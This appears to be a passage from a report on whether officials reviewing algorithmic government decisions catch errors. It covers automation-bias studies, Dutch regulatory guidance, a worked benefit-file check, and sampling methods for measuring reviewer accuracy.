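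Authorities can improve both approaches with little effort. Barkhuysen and van Boven ask why online forms do not include a button for objections, or at least explain how to object on paper, as some Dutch municipalities do. In Estonia, according to Nyman-Metcalf, a public online service must let people resume or restart an application after an error, and the provider may be liable if it does not. Mrs Ratatouille would not learn from either measure that the 2019 closure mattered. To learn that before the refusal took effect, she would need to see the program's comparison. She would also need a way to answer it, and an official would have to read her answer.

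## Do reviewers find the errors?

An official who reads Mrs Ratatouille's answer can help her only by recognising that the program's result is wrong and replacing it. Laws that require a human check depend on officials being able to do this. Researchers have tested whether child protection staff, judges, civil servants, bankers and recruiters can. Their findings differ, and much of the difference seems to come from what the reviewers knew besides the algorithm's result.

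### Green's doubts about 41 policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 documents from around the world that called for human oversight, most of them laws or bills. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed the official's discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, though none of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely. Their combined criteria were that a reviewer should be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. These criteria are close to Maxwell's conditions for a real intervention.

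Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies ask. People who are free to disagree often reject good results and accept bad ones. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, so more people stayed in custody. Explaining a result could make people trust it more even when it was wrong. Automation bias also persisted among people who had been trained and explicitly instructed to verify the machine's output.

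His second objection, a political one, was that an authority can promise human oversight, introduce a poor algorithm, and later blame its front-line staff for the errors. Green therefore wanted agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

Much of his evidence concerns predictions of people's future behaviour, and some comes from experiments with laypeople. He mentions only in passing a study in which trained staff overrode many real errors.

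### Wrong scores on a child welfare hotline

That study comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that uses administrative records to estimate how likely it is that the authorities will remove a child from home, or that somebody will call about the child again. The program expresses these estimates as scores from 1 to 20. If the score for removal is 18 or more, it flags the call, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave the report uninvestigated.

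Some database queries then wrongly returned zeros, so the program calculated scores from incomplete histories. The French pupil's parents could see the 0.000 in her file, but the call workers saw only a final score, without the values used to calculate it.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that the program should have displayed and compared them with the workers' decisions. They left out families with an open investigation and calls that the law required the county to investigate. Their data covered January 2015 to December 2017 and contained 27,575 records, one for each child in 11,802 cases.

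| Score on the worker's screen | Score that should have appeared | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Any | 66% |
| Flagged | Too low for a flag | 57% |
| 11 to 15 | Higher | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |

The workers coped well with scores that were too low. At the same displayed score, they investigated underestimated cases about twice as often as other cases. Among cases that deserved a flag, the share they investigated hardly varied with the displayed score, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. Later events supported their judgment. Of the investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of the underestimated ones led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

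The workers had more trouble with scores that were too high. They left 43 per cent of wrongly flagged cases uninvestigated, compared with 34 per cent of all flagged cases. Their detection rate, meaning the share of wrong results that reviewers correct, was therefore only about nine percentage points above the rate at which they left flagged cases uninvestigated in general. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no similarly clear pattern for overestimates. Call workers may prefer an unnecessary visit to a missed case of abuse. Overestimates are the errors that matter to a family under false suspicion or a benefit claimant with an inflated fraud score.

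Besides the program's score, the workers had what the caller had told them and the county's data system, which held hundreds of items on the people involved. When the program read a family's history as zero, the correct history was still in that system. The staff had learned to make these decisions before the program existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. Even a worker who did not suspect a fault could form her own view from the call and the records, and that view tended to agree with the score the program should have produced.

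Retrospective data cannot separate these influences, and the researchers doubt whether people hired after the program's introduction would do as well. Even a corrected score can lead to the wrong decision, since a family just below the threshold may still need a visit. Most of the errors were also small. Even so, the study is the best evidence here that officials can resist wrong results in real work, and it limits Green's conclusion. The workers also took the program into account. After its introduction, they investigated 71 per cent of the cases that deserved a flag, up from 58 per cent, while the share of all cases they investigated remained around 45 per cent.

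### Experiments with civil servants and other professionals

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, published together in 2023. Participants received a prediction that a teacher would perform badly or well, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert in any of the experiments.

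This is only partly good news. If 40 per cent of officials follow a wrong prediction whether it comes from a program or a colleague, they show no special deference to machines, but 40 per cent still get the case wrong. The study measured deference, so it is little help in estimating how many errors an official would find in ordinary files.

In the second experiment, participants more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, again regardless of the prediction's source. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had recently made officials more alert. If that is right, their alertness might fade as they forget the scandal.

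The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied discrimination on a larger scale, though not with officials. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 bankers and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well an applicant they had chosen had done.

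One group decided alone, and two others saw grades from an AI system. The "fair" system left out gender and nationality, while the "generic" one used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, since participants followed the two systems equally often. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic one they discriminated against women. The fair system did not remove the nationality bias.

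Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless describe their participants as averse to algorithms rather than biased in favour of them. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, participants chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following either system throughout. The two findings are compatible because advice that people often reject can still shift the average outcome in its direction. A low approval rate (the share of results that reviewers leave unchanged) would therefore look like vigorous oversight to an authority, even though the discrimination still affected decisions.

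The participants had neither a file nor a person in front of them, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have noticed a false entry. It is also hard to say which of their choices were errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* raises this as a general problem, because a system's provider and the authority using it may disagree about what is fair, which leaves no agreed correct outcome against which to measure a reviewer's bias. The paper concludes that, for now, only expert testimony could prove such a bias in a legal dispute. An error is much easier to identify when a payslip contradicts an averaged income.

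Susceptibility to automation bias also seems to vary between groups. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to it. The paper attributes the difference to training in decision-making and AI, but the academy selects its members, who may also differ from the public in other ways. It adds that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to reject good advice from a program. An authority that trains its staff to distrust a program could therefore find that they accept fewer of its errors but reject more of its correct decisions.

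### Broken legs, real and imagined

These experiments mostly concern results that are wrong on the information available. To correct for an ignored fact, the reviewer has to bring in information that the algorithm never had. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s of a formula that predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema this week. Someone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should discard the prediction, however accurate the formula usually is.

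The woman with appendicitis is a case of this kind. Her illness is unusual enough for the designers to have left it out. An official can verify it with one call to the hospital, and it settles whether she had a good reason. Few things an official notices about a person meet all three requirements. An applicant's nervous manner or untidy form may feel just as important, but it proves little.

Suppose that a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 900 of 1,000 cases, and that 20 of the 100 wrong answers are due to "broken legs", decisive facts that the formula doesn't take into account. An official who overrides only those 20 raises the number of correct decisions to 920. If she also follows hunches in 100 other cases, and the hunches are no better than chance, she will correct about eight more errors but turn about 92 correct answers into wrong ones. She ends up with about 836 correct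 decisions, fewer than the formula's 900.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured something very similar among bail judges in a large American city. The judges had to decide whom to release before trial based only on the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or commit a new offence. NBER, the research organisation that circulated the paper, says in its summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, that the judges could see the algorithm's score, its recommendation and reports on the information behind them. The cases date from October 2016 to March 2020.

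To avoid penalizing judges for being more lenient, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. In a hypothetical example, a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 128 of them miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would have released the 800 with the lowest scores. If only 120 of those had done so, the judge's overrides made the decisions worse.

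Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges dealt with similar people. The researchers could therefore use the behaviour of defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate how those detained by strict judges would have behaved.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random. On average, discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. The results held for different definitions of misconduct and different groups of defendants. The peer-reviewed version, published later in the Review of Economic Studies, also gives the 90 per cent figure.

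The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so counting overrides would not have told them apart. They were also alike in experience, politics and demographic background, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker judges to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to detain other defendants whose records indicated a low risk.

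Angelova and colleagues mention similar findings from other fields. Managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires, and many doctors who departed from guidelines on a heart condition did no better than chance. These findings support Green's view that a general freedom to override does not improve results on average. They also qualify his view, because some people do override well, and binding everyone to the algorithm would lose their corrections.

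How far the 90 per cent figure applies to administrative decisions depends on the task. A bail judge predicts behaviour, and even the best prediction will often be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast such forecasts with diagnostic tasks, where people can in principle find out the truth. Checking whether a pipe burst in 2019 or a mother boarded her flight is a diagnostic task. The program has no information about such facts, so an official who checks them against a document is not competing with a statistical model. The bail study therefore gives officials no reason to ignore an insurer's letter. It is a better guide to judgements such as a fraud score or a caseworker's feeling that a claimant is unreliable.

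The bail judges and call workers also received their additional information as part of their normal work, from a hearing or a telephone call. None of these studies measured how often officials find an ignored fact by contacting someone about a file that looks complete. The Australian interviews in which job seekers disclosed new information suggest that asking can bring out such facts, but those job seekers already knew their payments were at risk.

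### Conditions that change how people review

Research has measured the effects of incentives and independent information, though not always on the accuracy of decisions. The evidence on the effects of time comes mainly from other kinds of work. Regular feedback to reviewers on their own decisions has mostly been recommended rather than tested.

The clearest evidence on incentives comes from bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that a recommendation for lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations had this effect even when the algorithm's predictions did not change. A judge therefore learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation. Judges probably became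 more lenient because following the recommendation left them less exposed to blame if the defendant offended again. Maxwell feared the same effect among officials who must justify rejecting a result but not accepting it.

The effect was uneven, however. Judges differed in how closely they followed the recommendations, and Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. Her results show that incentives change what officials do, but not that any particular incentive makes them more accurate. Participants in the Commission's experiment earned more if they chose well, yet they did no better with AI advice than without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which holding people socially accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias. However, Green lists written reasons and supervisors'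 approval for overrides among the measures that still need evaluation.

Access to independent information has the most direct support as a way to help reviewers find errors. Besides the hotline study, Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment with radiologists in which AI predictions did not increase correct decisions on average unless they also received contextual information about the patient. The information has to come from a source separate from the program, because hotline workers who saw only a summary of the values behind the score would have seen the same false zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider that such a summary might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

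In experiments that Green cites, people made better use of an algorithm if they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. This takes longer, because the official does the whole task herself, but it keeps the suggestion from influencing her initial judgment. Authorities could test this approach on real files without changing any law.

Earlier studies found that time pressure and complex tasks may increase reliance on automated advice. Many of the studies of automation bias involved pilots, medical diagnosis or industrial control systems, so they do not establish a minimum review time for an administrative file. This research does not show whether six minutes would have been enough for a Parcoursup application, although 36 seconds leaves little time to open a second source. The hotline staff had time to inspect the records, but the county did not vary how much time they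 had, so the effect of that time is unknown.

Feedback is the least tested of the four. The bankers and recruiters complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the algorithm. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, along with guidelines and continuous monitoring. The experiment tested none of these measures. People rely less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, but rejecting more of its results helps only if those results are wrong.

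It is also hard to give reviewers useful feedback. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have come to court. An official who approves a wrongful benefit cut will usually hear nothing unless the claimant appeals, and may take the silence as confirmation. The authority would have to find out which unchallenged decisions were wrong before it could give the official accurate feedback.

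## How to check one decision and a whole caseload

An authority must establish the correct results itself before it can tell its reviewers which decisions were wrong. It needs a way to check a single file thoroughly enough to settle the case, and a way to draw conclusions about the many files that nobody will check.

### One file in eight steps

Ms Novak, a fictional cleaner, receives a housing allowance of 400 euros a month. The law grants the full amount if her income over the last three months averaged no more than 1,200 euros a month, and it deducts 50 cents for every euro above that limit. Back pay counts toward the months in which she earned it. If a child lives in her household, the limit rises by 300 euros.

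A program takes her pay from her employer's reports, which give 1,300 euros for April, 1,300 for May and 3,100 for June. It proposes to cut the allowance to 50 euros. The authority sends her these figures, and she replies with a short letter. An official then checks the proposal as follows:

1. Read the person's own account before looking at the result. Ms Novak writes that in June her employer finally paid wages it had owed her since last autumn, before she claimed the allowance. She adds that money is tight because she is also feeding her grandson.
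2. List the facts that the law makes relevant. These are her income, the months in which she earned it, and whether a child lives with her.
3. Mark the facts that the system never received. The employer's report gives a total for each month but not the period the money was for. The application form asked about "your children", so she did not mention a grandson.
4. Verify the inputs at their source. Her June payslip confirms the 3,100 euros and shows that 1,800 of it was back pay.
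5. Look for impossible or rare values. June's pay is more than double that of April or May, so it would have deserved a question even without the letter.
6. Recompute the result, once from the program's figures and once from the verified facts.
7. Ask what is unusual about the case. Most recipients are not feeding a grandchild, so the official phones her. The boy moved in with her in March, and his school confirms the address. This changes the calculation again.
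8. Decide, and record the reasons. The official leaves the allowance at 400 euros. Her note names the evidence for each fact and warns that the program may be miscounting other people's back pay.

| Calculation | Average income | Limit | Deduction | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program's figures | 1,900 euros | 1,200 euros | 350 euros | 50 euros |
| Without the back pay | 1,300 euros | 1,200 euros | 50 euros | 350 euros |
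| Without the back pay, with the grandson | 1,300 euros | 1,500 euros | None | 400 euros |

Calculating by hand from the program's figures also gives 50 euros, so an official who checked only the program's arithmetic would have approved the cut. The result was wrong because the program treated everything paid in June as earned in June and the form did not ask about grandchildren.

The order of the first steps matters most. An official who starts with "50 euros" on the screen will probably read the letter as an explanation of the June payment, raise the allowance to 350 euros and overlook the grandson. The experiments support forming a preliminary view first, but they did not test these eight steps on benefit files.

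The check can also lead to a worse result for the person. If Ms Novak's back pay had covered months in which she was already receiving the allowance, the authority might have overpaid her at the time.

### What published guidance asks for

This sequence is inferred from failures such as Affelnet and Robodebt and from the research on reviewers. No general law prescribes it, but most of the steps have some support in official guidance, particularly from the Netherlands.

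The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, set out what makes a human check more than a formality in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025), and published the final version in July. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises the final version as a set of requirements, including that reviewers consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs and have real authority to override it. But the regulator presented the document as practical help in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). Organisations had asked during the consultation whether it would be binding or advisory, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*.

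The binding rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, so an organisation may depart from the guidance, but it must then show in some other way that its officials really decide. If the human check is not meaningful, the decision counts as solely automated and needs one of the article's exceptions.

The regulator applied the final version in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an explanation attached to a letter of August 2025 to the Dutch tax administration. It named three conditions for a meaningful check:

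- The employee has access to all the relevant data, including anything the person concerned can add, and can take individual circumstances into account.
- The employee is competent to make the decision and understands in outline how the tool reached its result.
- The employee can go against the algorithm and does so when necessary. Time pressure or an unclear system can undermine this.

The March draft is more specific about what a reviewer does with a file. The right-hand column of this table contains the parts of the eight steps that go beyond it:

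| Step | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, March draft | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Read the account first | Warns that whatever reviewers see first influences their judgement | Starting every file with the person's account |
| List the relevant facts | Suggests that organisations and reviewers list the factors together, and that reviewers may add others | Taking the list from the law, not from the form |
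| Mark missing facts | Asks whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm or can get it | A written mark for each missing fact |
| Verify inputs | Says this may be necessary, especially for exceptional data | Verifying every input that decides the result |
| Look for rare values | Gives the examples of a misplaced comma and an address field left empty for someone's protection | Automatic referral of such files to an official |
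| Recompute | Expects a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results | Calculating twice |
| Ask what is unusual | Wants reviewers to consider individual circumstances and sometimes contact the person | Asking even if the file looks regular |
| Record reasons | Wants training to enable reviewers to justify accepting or rejecting a result | Writing down the reasons in both cases |

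The regulator said it did not intend its draft as a checklist, because not every point suits every process. It also warned that asking for more information can burden the person, and that reviewers should not collect more data than they need. In Ms Novak's case, the official has to know where the boy lives but does not need to ask why he left his parents. The answer might include health data that the law specially protects.

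The draft gives an example from Polish employment offices of the pressure Maxwell described. Staff there used a profiling algorithm, and their handbook said that the system recorded every change. A trainer warned them not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overrode the algorithm.

The American guidance focuses more on the organisation around the reviewer. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on public benefits by two advocacy organisations, recommends that agencies state how far staff may depart from a result. An official who could change Ms Novak's allowance by at most 100 euros would have to set it at 150 even though they knew 400 was right. The report also advises agencies not to reward speed and to give staff enough time and information to use their powers. It acknowledges that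 research does not yet establish which form of oversight works best in benefits, or what training reviewers need.

Merely stating that a human check takes place is worth little. The Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) uses more than 100 tools to select cases for closer attention, and it reported human intervention for over three quarters of them. The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, replied that the Belastingdienst still had to assess whether this intervention was meaningful. In its response, the Belastingdienst said the regulator's serious concerns included that such a check was sometimes missing, or that it had not yet been able to demonstrate one.

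### Why the approval rate misleads

An authority cannot show that its checks are meaningful by reporting its approval rate, because a good team and a harmful one can have the same rate. The rate is easy to calculate, since the system already holds both the program's results and the final decisions.

Suppose a program makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which 200 are wrong. Two teams each review all of them and change 100:

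| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |
| Wrong results corrected | 100 | 10 |
| Right results spoiled | 0 | 90 |
| Errors remaining | 100 | 280 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 5% |
| Share of right results spoiled | 0% | 0.9% |

Without review, 200 errors would have remained. Team A's review reduces that number to 100, while Team B's increases it to 280.

A different approval rate would be no more informative. A perfect team would change exactly the 200 wrong results and approve 98 per cent. A team that changed 200 results at random would also approve 98 per cent, but it would correct about 4 errors and introduce about 196 new ones.

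The detection rate clearly separates the two teams, but it is not enough on its own, because a team could reach 100 per cent by reversing every result. The authority also has to know how many correct results its reviewers reverse. In this example there are 49 correct results for every wrong one, so a team that corrects half of the errors does not reduce the total number of errors if it also reverses just over 1 per cent of the correct results.

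Both measures should distinguish errors that harm the person from errors in the person's favour. A combined figure would have hidden how much more trouble the Allegheny hotline workers had with scores that were too high than with scores that were too low. For decisions about amounts, a change counts as a correction only if the new amount is right. Raising Ms Novak's allowance from 50 to 350 euros would have helped her, but the amount would still have been wrong.

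The approval rate is useful as a warning signal. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls the frequency of overrides a starting point for further investigation, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to record when and how staff intervene, partly to find out whether staff treat some groups worse. If the rate falls from 99 to 94 per cent in the week after a software update, somebody should check the update. If 2 per cent of the program's results are wrong, an official who approves 2,000 in a row has probably let about 40 errors through. But an authority should not set a target for overrides, because staff who have to change 2 per cent of results will change correct ones if they find too few errors.

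### Testing the reviewers

Wrongful changes are quick to find because only the results that reviewers changed need checking. If a full check takes half an hour, a second official can check a team's 100 changes in 50 hours, and would find Team B's 90 mistakes within two weeks.

Missed errors are much harder to find because they are among the 9,900 results that each team approved, and checking all of those would take 4,950 hours per team. An authority can instead plant known errors, or have officials decide a random sample of cases again.

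The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests the first method in its draft and calls it mystery shopping, after the fake customers shops use to test their staff. An organisation deliberately gives its reviewers misleading data or results and checks whether they notice. For example, it could copy a closed file, change the monthly pay from 1,300 euros to 13,000 and leave the real payslip attached. If reviewers catch 50 of 100 such errors, their detection rate for this kind of error is about 50 per cent.

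The draft does not specify the details of such tests, which affect what the figure means. The system has to stop a planted file before a letter or a payment goes out. The authority should also plant odd-looking results that are right, since a team that rejected everything unusual would otherwise get a perfect score. Planted files should be rare. If every fifth file contained an error, reviewers would soon expect one and look harder than they normally do.

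Most planted errors test only whether reviewers notice what is in the file. To test whether they find ignored facts, the authority would need a colleague to play the claimant and answer the telephone. An official who never calls will not learn about the missing grandson. The regulator also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly, so an authority would do well to announce the tests and use the results for training before it considers disciplining anyone.

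In the second method, blind re-decision, an official decides the case again without knowing the program's result or the first official's decision. The American law professors David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho have proposed similar benchmarking for government algorithms. An agency sets aside a random group of cases, has officials decide them without the algorithm, and compares the outcomes with the algorithm's. The Dutch draft also recommends giving reviewers some cases to decide without the algorithm, but mainly to keep their reviews from becoming routine and to test their judgement.

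If the two decisions differ, either could be wrong. Suppose officials re-decide 600 cases, the program was wrong in 12 of them, and the officials make mistakes in 2 per cent of cases. The officials' mistakes would produce about 12 more disagreements. Someone else therefore has to settle each disagreement from the evidence, contacting the person affected if necessary. Two matching decisions can also both be wrong if they relied on the same incomplete file, so the authority should contact people in some of the cases where the decisions agree.

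### What a random sample can show

If officials re-decide 300 random files from a caseload of 100,000 and find no errors, the caseload may still contain errors. If 1 per cent of all decisions were wrong, each file in the sample would have a 99 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all 300 were right would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or 4.9 per cent. A higher error rate would make a clean sample less likely.

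The officials can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is no higher than 1 per cent, which still allows for up to 1,000 wrong decisions. For a sample with no errors, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of files checked, so an authority would need 3,000 files without an error to rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent with the same confidence.

If officials find 12 errors in a random sample of 600 files from a caseload of 100,000, the best estimate of the error rate is 2 per cent, or 2,000 wrong decisions. Another sample might have contained 8 errors or 17. The 95 per cent interval, a range calculated so that it would include the true rate in about 95 of 100 such samples, runs from about 1.1 to 3.5 per cent, so the caseload could plausibly contain between 1,100 and 3,500 wrong decisions. The size of the caseload hardly affects the interval as long as the sample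 is a small part of it. A sample of 600 files therefore gives an estimate about as precise for two million cases as for 20,000.

These calculations assume that the officials find every error in the files they sample. If they find only half, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of almost 2 per cent, and 12 errors in 600 files suggest a true rate of about 4 per cent.

A sample of this size is less useful for measuring the detection rate, because it contains few wrong results. If the program was wrong in 12 of the 600 cases and the original reviewers had corrected 6, their detection rate was 50 per cent in the sample, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 25 to 75 per cent. With 100 planted errors, of which reviewers found 50, the interval would run from about 40 to 60 per cent. Planted errors give a more precise figure but leave out the kinds of error nobody thought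 of, which the random sample includes.

A program can also treat one group badly without this showing in the average. Suppose it gets the decision wrong for all 200 recipients who live on houseboats. A random sample of 600 files from a caseload of 100,000 has about a 30 per cent chance of including none of them. In the British Child Benefit scheme, the wrongly matched families in Northern Ireland were such a group, and claimants there made up only about 3.5 per cent of the enquiries. An authority that suspects a group is being treated badly should draw extra files from that group and adjust for the extra files when it calculates the overall error rate.

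Even a precise estimate does little for the people with wrong decisions. If 2,000 of 100,000 decisions are wrong, an authority that checks a sample of 600 will correct only about 12 of them. The authority also can't answer an appeal by citing a low error rate. If Ms Novak complained about a cut to 50 euros, it would still have to find out what she had earned and who lived with her, even if 98 per cent of its decisions were right.

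### Faults that one file does not reveal

An official who checks Ms Novak's file can restore her allowance, but the program still counts back pay in the wrong month for everyone else. The official may well think the error is a one-off, because she sees only one late payment from one employer. If 1,500 other recipients also received back pay, many of their allowances are probably wrong too.

An official may even confirm a result that contains such a fault. If the staff handbook says to add up the last three monthly totals, every official who follows it will arrive at 50 euros. The Australian staff who averaged annual income by hand reproduced the program's error in the same way.

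Recording the cause of each error makes a common fault easier to recognise. If 5 of the 12 errors in a sample involve back pay, those 5 are unlikely to be isolated slips. The authority can then search its data for everyone whose pay in one month was more than double their pay in the other two. An official still has to check what the extra money was for, because some of these people will have had a bonus or worked overtime, but the search reduces 100,000 files to a manageable number.

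The authority can also test the program by entering invented claimants whose correct results it knows. A claimant with Ms Novak's circumstances should receive 400 euros. If the program allows 50, or has nowhere to enter the back pay and the grandson, the fault will also affect other people. Someone who has read the law but not the program's specification should work out the correct results. Otherwise the test may repeat the Australian employment department's mistake of testing software only against its own business rules.

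People outside the authority often notice a pattern of errors first. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that when an agency matches records across databases, recipients can spot a record that is not theirs more easily than staff can. Legal aid lawyers see many such cases and may see what they have in common. Their report recommends using information from appeals and customer service calls, and overseeing both individual decisions and the system as a whole.

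Reviewers need a way to report what they notice, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns organisations against making reviewers responsible for the whole process. The official who finds the back pay should be able to send one message and return to her files. Someone else has to be responsible for the program, correct it and reopen the earlier decisions, including decisions about people who never complained.

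### Choosing files when staff are few

Few authorities have enough staff time to carry out eight steps for every file. Suppose a program produces 10,000 results a month, of which 600 would stop a payment and 1,400 would reduce one. The authority has four reviewers with 147 working hours each, or 588 hours in total. At half an hour per file, they can fully check 1,176 files.

When reviewers choose which decisions to check first, they should consider how much harm an error would do and how likely a check is to find it, as well as how often errors occur. If 4 per cent of notices for a 50-euro fee are wrong, the expected loss is 2 euros per notice. If only 2 per cent of decisions to cut a benefit by 350 euros a month are wrong, the expected loss is 7 euros per decision in the first month alone, and it falls on people who may need the money for rent. A check is more likely to find an error in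 a file with an unread letter or a contradictory payslip than in one that looks complete.

On this reasoning, the reviewers could divide their month as follows:

| Files | Number | Reason for checking them |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the program would stop | 600 | The person may lose their whole income |
| Reductions with an unread statement, a rare value or conflicting records | 276 | A check is most likely to find an error |
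| Random files from all 10,000 results | 300 | Errors may occur where nobody expects them |

A program can find rare values and conflicting records, but it should not rank the files by its own confidence in the results. For example, a program that ranks by marks would classify a pupil whose marks were wrongly recorded as zero as a very clear case.

The random files should include payments the program would grant in full, since it may grant too little or pay someone who is not entitled. German tax offices must also select some returns at random for full examination. A draft by the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, recommends adding randomly chosen people to those an algorithm selects for review, so that reviewers cannot assume the selection is right. In its explanation to the tax administration, the regulator also advises comparing a tool's selections with a random sample to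 see whether the tool picks members of a particular group too often. It expects the administration to show that its tools find more violations than random selection would.

The authority should keep the results of the 300 random files separate, because only they can be used to estimate the overall error rate.

This plan leaves at least 1,000 reductions without a full check. Some of those case files may contain a letter, and an authority that has to consider what people tell it cannot ignore a letter because the month's quota is full. The authority can continue the payment until an official has read the file, though it may have to recover some money later. It can also let the program complete only favourable decisions by itself, as Canada does for the eligibility of some visa applicants.

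Fully checking all 2,000 stops and reductions would take 1,000 hours a month, or about seven reviewers, not counting checks of randomly selected files. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise agencies to include such costs when deciding whether to adopt a system, because oversight will probably offset some of the efficiency they hope to gain. An authority that has budgeted for four reviewers would have to hire three more or limit the number of cuts the program proposes.
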